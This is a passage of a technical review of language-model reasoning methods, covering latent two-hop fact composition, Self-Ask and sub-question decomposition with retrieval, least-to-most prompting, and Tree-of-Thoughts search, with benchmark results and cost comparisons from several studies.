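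Written reasoning has improved faster than latent reasoning, at least up to GPT-5.5. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report results for 14 models, from GPT-2 onwards, on 43 benchmarks without CoT. They estimated how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes correctly half the time. This time horizon doubled roughly every year across successive models, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. A similar measure for software tasks with CoT doubled about twice as fast, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out.

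### Too few layers for the second lookup

The network may fail because it finds the bridge entity too late to complete the second lookup, and measurements by Biran and colleagues support this explanation.

Balesni and colleagues tested a version of this with their invented couples. If the network stored each fact in a random layer, the first-hop fact would lie below the second-hop fact in half of all pairs, so a model limited only by layer order should get at least half of the questions right. Accuracy was at chance, and the two open models in the experiment didn't even give the correct city more probability than a city from another question.

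They then tried to make Llama 3 8B store the facts in the right order by training only the lower layers (0–12) on the first-hop facts, only layers 12–24 on the second-hop facts, and finally the whole network on two-hop questions. The model still couldn't combine new pairs of facts. This suggests that having the facts in the right order isn't enough, but the result isn't conclusive, because training in stages also made the model worse at single hops and the last stage could change every layer.

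In another attempt, Balesni and colleagues rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether having the bridge entity early would have helped.

Filler tokens raise accuracy without adding layers, which is hard to explain by depth alone. *Layer-Order Inversion* raises a more basic doubt about whether the hops of a real question correspond to successive groups of layers. Still, Biran and colleagues corrected many wrong answers by running a late hidden state through earlier layers again, so something about the position of the bridge entity matters for facts learned in pretraining.

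### Facts the upper layers can't look up

Finding the bridge entity early doesn't help if the upper layers don't contain the second fact. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this was the problem in their eight-layer model, whose upper layers had learned only to put finished answers into words. As evidence, they showed that for one-hop questions, multiplying the hidden state at layer 5 by a single fixed matrix gave almost exactly the final hidden state. This simple conversion is enough once the model has found the answer. It worked much less well for two-hop questions because at layer 5 the model still had to look up a fact.

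If the upper layers lack the facts, training them on the facts should help. Zhang and colleagues continued training only layer 5 and above on single facts presented as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failed combinations rose substantially. They also tried a looped transformer, which runs its output through the same layers a second time. The four upper layers shared their weights with the four lower ones, so any fact available to the first pass was also available to the second. This model learned every type of combination.

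Looping is also one proposed but unconfirmed explanation for Astra's results. Subramani suggests that a second pass gives a model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, and that it can carry over much more than one written token could. According to Subramani, OpenAI credits a more intelligent model, not recurrence. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, treats the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours.

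Looping doesn't always work, either. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on two-hop questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of them. This test is harder than the one Zhang and colleagues used, where the model had never seen the particular fact combined with another but had usually seen the entity in other combinations.

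Zhang and Chen then built looped models that convert the bridge entity into a token embedding, the form in which a written word enters the network, before the second pass. Two of the three variants answered almost all of the questions when trained to predict only the answer. When training instead covered every token in the text, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and later declined. The decline came from the second hop, although the model could still recall both facts.

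### Facts never seen in a combination

The training data may matter more than the architecture. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes training GPT-2 models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. For only some of these people, the training data also included texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

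The experimenters compared nine ways of writing the additional texts, then trained the models on questions about some of the people in those texts. On two-hop questions about the others, the best mixture reached 76% accuracy. Accuracy never exceeded 2% for people who had appeared only in biographies. On three-hop questions, it stayed at 1–2% for everyone. A Llama-style model gave similar results.

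Surprisingly, accuracy depended on whether the texts named the bridge entity. Texts that left it out, as a two-hop question does, raised accuracy to 54% in ordinary prose and 71% in a terse database format. Texts that named it had no effect by themselves, and accuracy stayed at 2%. So reading written-out combinations of facts did not teach these models to combine facts without writing the steps.

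The paper concludes that an entity has to appear in combinations during pretraining before a model can combine facts about it internally. Venuto and Venuto's result seems to contradict this, because their model combined facts that had never appeared in any combination. Besides their original form, these facts had appeared in training only with a placeholder in front, in the position of a second hop. This worked only when the facts that did appear in combinations were also repeated this way, presumably so that the model would handle both groups the same way.

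I think the two results are compatible, because the studies held out different things.

Venuto and Venuto held out 5% of the facts about 200 entities, so nearly every entity still appeared in other combinations, whereas the GPT-2 experiment held out whole people. A model may need some training examples in which an entity is the starting point of a second hop, and combinations usually provide them.

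This would also explain the mixed result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of a fictional person's favourite programming language, although it had never seen that person in a combination. Only the first hop was invented, and the second started from a real language that the model had probably met in many indirect descriptions during pretraining. When both hops were invented, the second started from a fictional spouse who had appeared in no combination, and the model failed. All of their mixed questions had an invented first hop. A good test of this explanation would be to ask questions with a real first hop and an invented second one, which the model should fail.

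### Facts given in the prompt

Storage can't be the whole problem, because small models also struggle when both facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The two-hop test gives the birth years of three people, then pairs each of three more people with someone from the first group born in the same year. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone from the second group. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

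Almost every model scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models answered at least 99.1% of the one-hop questions correctly without the unrelated text. Allen-Zhu concludes that latent two-hop reasoning emerges late in ordinary pretraining, and recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training.

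Balesni and colleagues had more success with facts in the prompt, using Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size. The two studies don't necessarily disagree, because Llama 3 8B had much more training, including training to follow instructions, and Balesni and colleagues looked for any sign of composition, whereas Allen-Zhu looked for reliable performance. Larger models can combine facts in the prompt well. In the January 2026 experiment, Opus 4.5 made no errors on two or three hops and got more than 75% right on four when the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop and repeated the question and tables. Its failures without the tables therefore come more from retrieving facts from memory in sequence than from following a chain.

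### Why writing the bridge entity down helps

These explanations disagree about what goes wrong inside the network, but writing out the bridge entity avoids all of the proposed causes. The written name enters at the first layer, so it doesn't matter how late the first lookup finished, and the upper layers need no copy of the second fact. The model also doesn't need training on combinations that include the entity, because only a one-hop question remains. This also holds when the facts are in the prompt, where even Allen-Zhu's smallest models answered one-hop questions easily. Zhang and Chen imitate part of this inside the network by converting the bridge entity into a token embedding.

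The ability to reason without written steps still matters when a model does write them out. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can do two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep in a chain of the same length. A model like Astra may not need to write out any steps for an easy two-hop question, while a GPT-3 model often did.

None of this gives Self-Ask an advantage over CoT, since both methods have the model write out the bridge entity. If Self-Ask does better, it must be for another reason, such as helping the model identify the right sub-question or making it less likely to skip one.

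## Self-Ask and supplied sub-questions on multi-hop questions

Later papers that re-ran Self-Ask mostly gave it a search engine or retrieved text, so it is hard to tell how much the sub-questions help by themselves.

### The prompt, line by line

Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, print the full Self-Ask prompts they used. Each one opens with an instruction to answer by way of follow-up questions and intermediate answers, or directly if no follow-ups are necessary. Three solved examples come next. One of them asks for the birth year of the American rapper featured on "Remember Me Ballin'", a single by Indo G, and its lines run as follows:

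1. The question.
2. The decision. The line reads "Are follow up questions needed here:" and the example answers "Yes."
3. The first follow-up, which asks for the name of the rapper.
4. Its intermediate answer, Gangsta Boo.
5. The second follow-up, which asks in which year Gangsta Boo was born.
6. Its intermediate answer, 1979.
7. The final answer, again 1979, after the words "So the final answer is:".

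The new question follows the examples, and the model continues in the same format. It can write the second follow-up only after answering the first, because the second contains the name from that answer. The number of follow-ups can vary. In another example, the question is which of two films came out first. The follow-ups are about each film's release date, and neither depends on the other.

All nine examples that Shao and colleagues used for HotpotQA and two similar datasets answer "Yes" on the decision line, so a model that copies the pattern will nearly always answer "Yes" too. For models smaller than the largest GPT-3, Press and colleagues put the "Yes" into the prompt. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) also did this when they re-ran the method in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can recognise a question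 that needs no decomposition.

When Self-Ask has a search engine, the program runs a search after each follow-up, adds the results to the prompt and lets the model continue. In the version by Shao and colleagues, each search returned five Wikipedia paragraphs. The program placed these above the original question, and the model then wrote the intermediate answer itself. Shao and colleagues allowed up to five searches, and the method averaged about three model calls and 15 paragraphs per question.

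### How much the search contributes

Shao and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, to compare the methods on four sets of multi-hop questions: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. 2WikiMultiHopQA draws on Wikipedia and Wikidata. MuSiQue joins single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops, but Shao and colleagues used only the two-hop questions. Bamboogle is a set of 125 questions by Press and colleagues. *Erase to Improve* (2025) explains that it contains questions a single Google query can't answer.

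A language model judged the answers, because exact matching would mark "Netherlands" wrong when the reference answer is "Dutch". The table gives the percentage it judged correct:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 44.8 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 28.0 |
| CoT, no search | 50.0 | 44.0 | 28.6 | 60.0 |
| Direct answer, one search | 53.3 | 43.6 | 26.5 | 43.2 |
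| CoT, one search | 65.5 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 57.6 |
| Self-Ask, a search per follow-up | 64.8 | 55.9 | 42.9 | 54.8 |

Self-Ask beats CoT without search by 12 to 15 points on the first three datasets. But most of that advantage disappears once CoT gets a single search for the original question. Self-Ask is then 4.8 points ahead on MuSiQue, about level on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and slightly behind on Bamboogle. Bamboogle has only 125 questions and the other datasets have 500 each, so chance could account for much of the remaining differences.

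With Llama 2 models, Shao and colleagues found that CoT with one search beat Self-Ask on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 6 to 8 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 2 to 6 points for the 70-billion one. They did not run Self-Ask without search, so their results can't show what the follow-up questions add when the model has to rely on its memory.

Bamboogle is the exception in the table, since CoT did best there without search. Searching for the original question found a paragraph containing the answer for only 20.8% of the Bamboogle questions, compared with 49.5% for HotpotQA. Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. In *Self-prompted Chain-of-Thought on Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2023) gave ChatGPT five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question, and its exact-match score fell from 22.4% to 15.8% on HotpotQA and also fell on their other three datasets.

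A better search engine may help. Su, Le and colleagues (2023) ran Self-Ask on Bamboogle with Google and Llama 2 70B in *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought*, and 49% of the answers matched the reference exactly. Shao and colleagues got 31.5% by the same measure, but they used a different model as well as a different search engine.

Su and colleagues also provide the clearest separation of decomposing from searching, although for their own method and not for Self-Ask. The model first rewrites the question as a chain of facts with numbered blanks. If a question asks about the flag of the country where the Bahamas Securities Exchange is based, the first fact links the exchange to country #1, and the second concerns the flag of #1. The blanks can then be filled from the model's memory or from a text search, with memory as the fallback. These are the exact-match scores for Llama 2 70B:

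| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33% | 14% |
| Chain of facts, filled from memory | 46% | 24% |
| Chain of facts, filled by text search, then memory | 62% | 39% |

Decomposing added 13 and 10 points, and searching added another 16 and 15. On Bamboogle, searching raised the score from 42% to 57%. However, the baseline is a direct answer. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, ordinary CoT without search improved on direct answers by 9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 12 on MuSiQue, also by exact match. The models and questions differ, but the gains are similar in size, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing down the intermediate facts, in whatever form.

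### The same text, with and without sub-questions

Another way to isolate the sub-questions is to give every method the same retrieved text. Zarrinkia and colleagues did this with 500 questions from each of three datasets and about 10,000 tokens of text per question. They used the original Self-Ask examples and inserted the text between these and the new question. A second prompt contained no examples and told the model to break the question into sub-questions, answer each from the text and combine the answers. The percentages of correct answers were:

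| Dataset and Llama 3 model | Direct answer | Self-Ask | Sub-question instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8B | 67.0 | 57.0 | 75.6 |
| HotpotQA, 70B | 78.0 | 70.0 | 79.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8B | 31.4 | 42.2 | 52.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 70B | 48.8 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| MuSiQue, 8B | 23.6 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| MuSiQue, 70B | 35.2 | 46.8 | 38.2 |

The sub-question instruction improved on direct answers in all six comparisons. Self-Ask did so in four, but scored 8 to 10 points below direct answers on HotpotQA. Both prompts have the model take much the same steps, so the difference probably comes from the details of the prompts. The Self-Ask examples show a model answering its own follow-up questions without any text to consult, and in these tests 10,000 tokens separated the examples from the question. The larger model handled this better, and it did best with Self-Ask on the two harder datasets.

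Some of the improvement over direct answers comes from the model attempting more questions. On MuSiQue, the 8B model declined to answer 52.0% of the questions when asked directly but 29.2% when told to write sub-questions. Attempting more questions helps a user who wants an answer, but it is different from reasoning better about questions the model would have attempted anyway.

Zarrinkia and colleagues also had the model write the question as a database query, in which variables such as ?x and ?y stand for the unknown entities. This did better than Self-Ask in five of the six comparisons. Compared with the plain sub-question instruction, it did better on all three datasets with the 70B model but worse on all three with the 8B model. The smaller model made more syntax errors in its queries, which may be part of the reason.

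### Sub-questions in search agents

Sub-questions can matter more for the search than for the reasoning. *SD-Search*, a 2026 paper on training models to search, includes an example in which the model has to find out when the father of Alexander of Masovia died. One of the systems compared put both hops into a single query, got back a page about Alexander, and reported Alexander's dates instead of his father's. The paper's proposed system first searched for the father, found Siemowit IV, and then searched for the date of Siemowit's death. In this one hand-picked example, the order matters because the second query contains a name that only the first search could provide.

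Some pipelines give up this advantage by writing all the sub-questions before the first search. Shaikh (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, measured what each part of such a pipeline contributes, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,000 questions from HotpotQA. The program searches for each sub-question in turn, and the model sees the results only when it writes the final answer. Exact-match scores were:

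| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Simple search for the whole question | 43.1% |
| Full pipeline, but searching only for the whole question | 51.9% |
| Full pipeline, but searching only for the first sub-question | 46.1% |
| Full pipeline, first two sub-questions | 52.9% |
| Full pipeline, up to five sub-questions | 53.2% |

Shaikh concludes that repeated searching is the main source of the improvement, because stopping after one sub-question lowers the score by 7.1 points. The second row suggests a different explanation, since it also involves only one search but scores just 1.4 points below the full pipeline. Searching for the first sub-question alone does badly because it looks for only half of the evidence. Most of the 10-point gain over simple search must come from other parts of the pipeline, such as a second model that re-ranks the search results. Decomposition also increased the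 time per question from 2.5 to 5.6 seconds.

Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet (2026), in *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG*, found that decomposition made the ranking of search results much worse on MuSiQue. The share of questions with a relevant document in the top five results fell from 100% to 6.3%, although the results as a whole covered more of the relevant topics. The average time per question rose from 22 to 75 seconds. On a small collection of technical documents, decomposition improved the ranking. The MuSiQue figures probably rest on very few questions, since one success in 16 would give 6.3%. They are therefore better evidence that decomposition can worsen the ranking than of how often it does.

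### How decomposition goes wrong

The model can write the wrong sub-questions. Su and colleagues hand-checked a sample of 50 errors that their method made on MuSiQue and attributed 26% to a faulty chain of facts and 52% to a failure to find or use the right information. The other 22% were correct answers worded differently from the reference. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, only 3% of 37 errors came from a faulty chain. This suggests that for questions whose wording spells out the hops, finding the facts is a bigger problem than decomposing the question.

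An error in one sub-answer can also carry through to the final answer. If a model names the wrong rapper in the Indo G example, its next follow-up will be about the wrong person's birth year, and it may answer that follow-up correctly. CoT has the same weakness, but searching for each follow-up adds chances for error, because any search result can lead the model to a wrong answer where it would have been right without searching.

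Shao and colleagues measured how often this kind of loss occurs. Self-Ask with search failed on 22% of the HotpotQA questions that CoT had answered correctly without search, and on 27–32% of such questions in the other three datasets. On Bamboogle, it missed about 20 of the 75 questions that CoT had answered correctly and correctly answered about 14 of the 50 that CoT had missed. Shao and colleagues suggest that the strict format makes the model too dependent on the quality of each follow-up question and its answer.

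Their own method avoids the format. The model writes an ordinary chain of thought after one search, the program uses the whole chain as the next search query, and the model then answers again from scratch with the new paragraphs. With two rounds, the method lost only 12% of those questions on HotpotQA and 22% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It scored 71.2% on HotpotQA overall, against 64.8% for Self-Ask, and made fewer calls to the model. Self-Ask scored slightly higher on MuSiQue. The method has a similar problem, though. In half of the 20 HotpotQA failures the researchers examined, completely wrong reasoning in the first round had misdirected the second search.

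Needless sub-questions use tokens, and each extra search brings in more text that may distract the model. *SteerSearch* (2026) includes a checklist for rejecting sub-questions that repeat an earlier search target or come after the answer has been reached. The checklist also rejects sub-questions that a search engine can't interpret, such as one about "that person" or one with an unfilled placeholder for a name. *RISE* (2025), whose decomposition examples are inspired by Self-Ask, uses GPT-4o to score sub-questions on similar criteria, including redundancy and logical order.

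Training can improve the sub-questions. *SEARCH-R* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decompose questions, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded good decompositions. The reinforcement learning helped, but adding more examples made only a marginal difference.

### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced least-to-most prompting, which separates decomposing a problem from solving it. The model first lists the sub-problems from easier to harder. It then solves them in that order, with all earlier sub-problems and their solutions in the prompt, and solves the original problem last. Self-Ask instead chooses each follow-up question after seeing the previous answer. Least-to-most prompting therefore suits problems whose structure is clear from the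 start.

Least-to-most prompting works well when the decomposition is mechanical. In one task, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" becomes "ke". The sub-problems are the first two words, then the first three, and so on. The examples in the prompt had two or three words, while the test lists had up to twelve. On twelve-word lists, the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 scored 74.0% with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with CoT. Giving CoT eight examples instead of two raised its score only to 38.4%, so the longer prompt wasn't the main reason for the difference.

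The difference was even larger on SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of the longer commands, while CoT solved 16.2%.

Least-to-most prompting gained very little over CoT on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues used a single solved example, about how many apples two girls have together, and deleted its list of sub-problems to make the CoT version. Accuracy was 62.39% with the list and 60.87% without. The list raised accuracy from 39.07% to 45.23% on problems that take five or more steps, but slightly lowered it on two-step problems. This fits the purpose of the method, which is to solve problems harder than the example.

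Zhou and colleagues report that once a person wrote the decomposition, the model could solve almost all of the GSM8K problems it had failed. They don't find this surprising, because most of the work in solving a word problem is finding the right sub-problems. A person who writes a decomposition for a problem the model has already failed can also put much of the solution into it.

Correct sub-problems aren't always enough, either. Models often failed on the harder mathematics problems that Wang, Ma and colleagues selected, even when the prompt included the sub-goals and their answers. Most of the multi-hop questions in this section are more like the list of words than these mathematics problems, because their wording shows what the hops are.

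### Supplied sub-questions in five languages

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model the right sub-questions. The model answers a question using documents in its prompt, which may be in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document, perhaps in French, identifies her as Shirley Temple. The second, perhaps in Arabic, mentions that she served as chief of protocol of the United States.

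The questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. To make sure each question required all of its documents, Meng and colleagues discarded any that the models could answer with one or more missing. This left 803 two-hop questions and 509 with three or four hops. GPT-4o-mini translated them from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

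The language of the second document mattered more than that of the first. Across four models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for word overlap with the reference answer, fell by 0.83 points when only the first document was in a different language from the question, and by 8.49 points when only the second was. The second document contains the answer, which the model then has to express in the language of the question, but the errors that Meng and colleagues examined were mostly factual mistakes and incomplete answers rather than faulty translations.

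They then asked the two sub-questions separately to find the compositional failures. These made up at most 18% of the wrong answers, a share reached with Chinese questions and Chinese documents. When the documents were in other languages, the share was at most 11%, so mixing languages did not make this kind of failure a larger share of the errors.

Asking the model to think step by step helped only partly with these failures. The researchers therefore tried a procedure in three stages:

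1. The model answers the first sub-question, which asks who played Corliss Archer.
2. The program inserts that answer into the second sub-question, which asks what government position Shirley Temple held, and the model answers it.
3. The model receives the original question again, along with both sub-questions and its own answers to them.

The average F1 score on the failure cases rose from 7.16% to 39.77%. The procedure also beat CoT on the full set of questions in every language. The dataset supplied correct sub-questions, and the model answered them itself. In a separate run, the researchers also supplied the correct sub-answers. This made little difference on the failure cases, where the model already knew the sub-answers, but a larger difference on the full set.

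The result is weaker evidence for decomposition than it looks. In a question like the one about Shirley Temple, the answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the whole question. If the model answers both sub-questions correctly, the third-stage prompt already contains the right answer and the model only has to repeat it. It is odd, then, that F1 reached only about 40%. Some of the remaining errors may come from wording or language, since the model sometimes answered in a different language from the question.

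The experiment also can't show that a model would benefit from sub-questions it wrote itself, which is why Meng and colleagues call their procedure a diagnostic upper bound. CoT, in which the model had to find its own steps, helped less. But the three-stage procedure also used three model calls instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sub-questions' quality.

### Correct answers without the first sub-answer

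Meng and colleagues also found the opposite of a compositional failure, in which the model answered a two-hop question correctly despite getting the first sub-question wrong and only the second right. When the documents were in different languages from the question, the share of correct two-hop answers that fit this pattern was highest for Chinese questions, at 33%. For English questions it was 12%, or 7% when the documents were also in English.

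The models probably did not guess from the second document alone, because the filter removed questions they could answer that way. The researchers also deleted parts of the input to measure how much each part raised the probability of the correct answer. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect, even when the model had failed the question about it. Inserting other documents on similar topics between the two made the model much less accurate in these cases. The model seems to use the information in the first document without being able to state it when asked. Alternatively, some of the first sub-answers may have been right but in the wrong language or form, which would make the 33% too high.

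These results show what the model can answer when asked separately. They don't show whether a model that writes out "Shirley Temple" then uses that name. One could test this by replacing the name in the model's text with that of another actress who held a different post and checking whether the final answer changes. The run with correct sub-answers is the closest to such a test, since changing the stated sub-answers changed the final scores. But it changed both sub-answers at once, and the second is already the final answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the model used the first.

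## Tree-of-Thoughts on Game of 24, creative writing and crosswords

Yao and colleagues designed ToT for problems where a poor first step can ruin the whole attempt and where, unlike in most multi-hop questions, the wording doesn't show which steps to take. In May 2023 they tested it with GPT-4 on three tasks they picked because GPT-4 did badly at them.

In the 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions, guided by rules of thumb about which branch looks best. Programmers wrote such rules by hand for the chess computer Deep Blue, and the Go program AlphaGo learned them through training. In ToT, the language model judges the branches by reasoning about them in words.

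### Four design choices

Applying ToT to a new task requires deciding what counts as a thought, or one step in the tree. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good, different ones, but large enough for the model to judge where each one leads. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too large to write coherently in one step.

The model can generate candidate thoughts in two ways. It can sample them by running the same CoT prompt several times independently, which works well for long thoughts such as paragraphs because two runs rarely produce the same one. For short thoughts such as equations, independent runs would often repeat each other, so the model instead lists several different next steps in response to a single prompt.

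There are also two ways to evaluate the resulting states. The model can rate each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure" or "impossible". It may look a few steps ahead, noticing for example that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, or use common sense, since 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. Or it can compare all the states in one prompt and vote for the most promising. Voting suits tasks such as writing, where it is easier to say which of two plans is better than to score either one. Running the evaluation several times and combining the results makes it more reliable but uses more compute.

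The last choice is the search algorithm. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for two tasks and depth-first search for the third:

| | Game of 24 | Creative writing | Crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | One equation | A plan for the passage | A word for one clue |
| Generator | Proposes a list | Samples 5 | Proposes a list, 5 times |
| Evaluator | Rates each state 3 times | Votes 5 times | Checks each unfilled clue |
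| Search | Breadth-first, keeps 5 | Breadth-first, keeps 1 | Depth-first, up to 100 steps |

### The two search algorithms

Breadth-first search advances all its partial solutions together, one step at a time. Its parameters are the number of steps T, the number of candidates k generated from each state, and the breadth b, the number of states kept after each step.

1. Start with one state, which contains only the problem.
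2. Have the generator produce up to k next thoughts for every surviving state. Each thought added to its state makes a new state.
3. Have the evaluator rate all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest ratings and drop the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete, then have the model write the answer from the best remaining state.

Depth-first search follows one line as far as it can before trying another. It also uses T and k, but it uses a threshold v instead of a breadth limit.

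1. If the current state is already T steps deep, record its answer.
2. Otherwise, have the generator produce up to k next thoughts and sort them from most to least promising.
3. Take the first one and rate the state it leads to. If the rating is above v, move to that state and start again from step 1.
4. If the rating is v or lower, skip that state and everything that could follow from it. This is pruning.
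5. When a state has no candidates left, return to the state before it and try the next candidate there. This is backtracking.

Only the depth-first version backtracks. In breadth-first search a dropped state never returns, so the method depends on keeping enough alternatives alive.

### A game with 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, each thought is an equation that combines two of the remaining numbers, so every solution takes exactly three steps. The first step has 36 possibilities, because there are six pairs of numbers and six ways to combine each pair (subtraction and division work in either direction). Here are four of them, with ratings that a sensible evaluator might give:

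| First step | Numbers left | Rating | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Sure | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Maybe | No |
| 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | Impossible | No |

The third rating is too high, but this does little harm. With b = 5, the search keeps five states, so it can keep a hopeless one as long as it also keeps a good one.

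From 4, 4 and 10, the model might next propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. With only two numbers left, the evaluator can try every operation. It should rate 4 and 6 as "sure", because 4 × 6 = 24, and 8 and 10 as "impossible". The model then multiplies 4 by 6 as the last step and writes the whole solution as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

If a CoT chain begins with 4 + 9 = 13, nothing the model writes afterwards can make 24 from the numbers left.

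### Results on 100 hard games

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from 4nums.com, which ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on the games ranked 901 to 1,000. An answer had to equal 24 and use each given number exactly once.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| CoT | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, revised up to ten times with feedback | 27% |
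| Direct answer, best of 100 | 33% |
| CoT, best of 100 | 49% |
| ToT, keeping one state | 45% |
| ToT, keeping five states | 74% |

About 60% of the CoT attempts had already failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24 or the equation was invalid. Only about one in ten of the other attempts succeeded, so the later steps were difficult too.

ToT achieved more than half of its gain over a single chain with b = 1. This version keeps only one state at each step and can't backtrack, so it differs from CoT mainly in comparing several candidates before committing to one. Keeping five states added another 29 points.

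Self-consistency did badly because most chains were wrong and because a game can have several solutions, which split the vote. For example, 4 × (9 + 10 − 13) is another correct solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13.

### Picking the right answer out of 100

"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of 100 chains solves it, so CoT could reach its 49% in practice only with a checker that recognises a correct answer. Assuming such a checker is reasonable for the Game of 24, where a few lines of code can check an equation, but it would not be for an essay. ToT chooses its answer using the model's own ratings. The comparison therefore favours CoT, but ToT still scored 25 points higher.

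The 49% also shows that chance alone doesn't explain the model's failures. If every chain had an independent 4% chance of solving any game, 100 chains per game would solve about 98% of the games. They solved only about half, so sampling more chains would probably have been a slow way to solve the rest.

Yao and colleagues report these costs per game:

| Method | Generated tokens | Prompt tokens | Cost |
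|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, best of 100 | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 |
| CoT, best of 100 | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 |
| ToT | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 |

ToT generated less text than 100 chains but cost over 50% more, and the reported number of prompt tokens doesn't account for the difference. At the time, OpenAI charged 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens for GPT-4. Those prices reproduce the costs of the other two methods, but they put ToT at only $0.37. The prompt count is probably a misprint, because 14,000 tokens instead of 1,400 would give $0.75. A higher count would also fit how ToT works, since it sends the model a new prompt for every state it expands or rates. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search visited about 70 states per game and called the model four times for each,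 once to propose steps and three times to rate them.

If this is right, ToT used about 19,500 tokens per game in total, while the 100 chains used 8,900. The two methods then generated similar amounts of text, but ToT used more total tokens and cost more. Its $0.74 would pay for about 157 chains. The 57 extra chains seem unlikely to close a gap of 25 points, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

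*Tree of Thoughts* points out some obvious savings, since its program always ran all three steps with five states, even after finding a solution or rating some of the five "impossible". A later tree search, in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), solved 81% of its games with 15,300 tokens per game, fewer than ToT used in that comparison.

### Creative writing

In the writing task, the model receives four random sentences and has to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. With ToT, GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times on which was best. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. With CoT, it wrote one plan and one passage.

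GPT-4 also graded the passages for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. The average score over 100 inputs was 6.19 for direct answers, 6.93 for CoT and 7.56 for ToT. Because the same model chose and graded the passages, part of the gain could reflect GPT-4's biases. But some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred ToT in 41 pairs and CoT in 21, and found the other 38 similar. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven among the 62 decided pairs would happen less than 2% of the time.

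However, the result provides little evidence about tree search. The program kept only one plan and never returned to the others, so in effect it chose the best of five twice. Yao and colleagues didn't compare this with voting on five complete CoT passages, which would have shown whether choosing a plan first makes a difference.

Passages that the model wrote directly and then revised up to five times, without a tree, scored 7.67, slightly above ToT. Revising the ToT passages raised their score to 7.91. ToT generated about 4,000 tokens per passage and cost $0.32, compared with 900 tokens and $0.07 for CoT.

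### Crosswords

The crosswords are a harder search problem. Each puzzle is a 5×5 grid with five clues across and five down, so every letter belongs to two words and one wrong word interferes with the five that cross it. Yao and colleagues tested on 20 puzzles.

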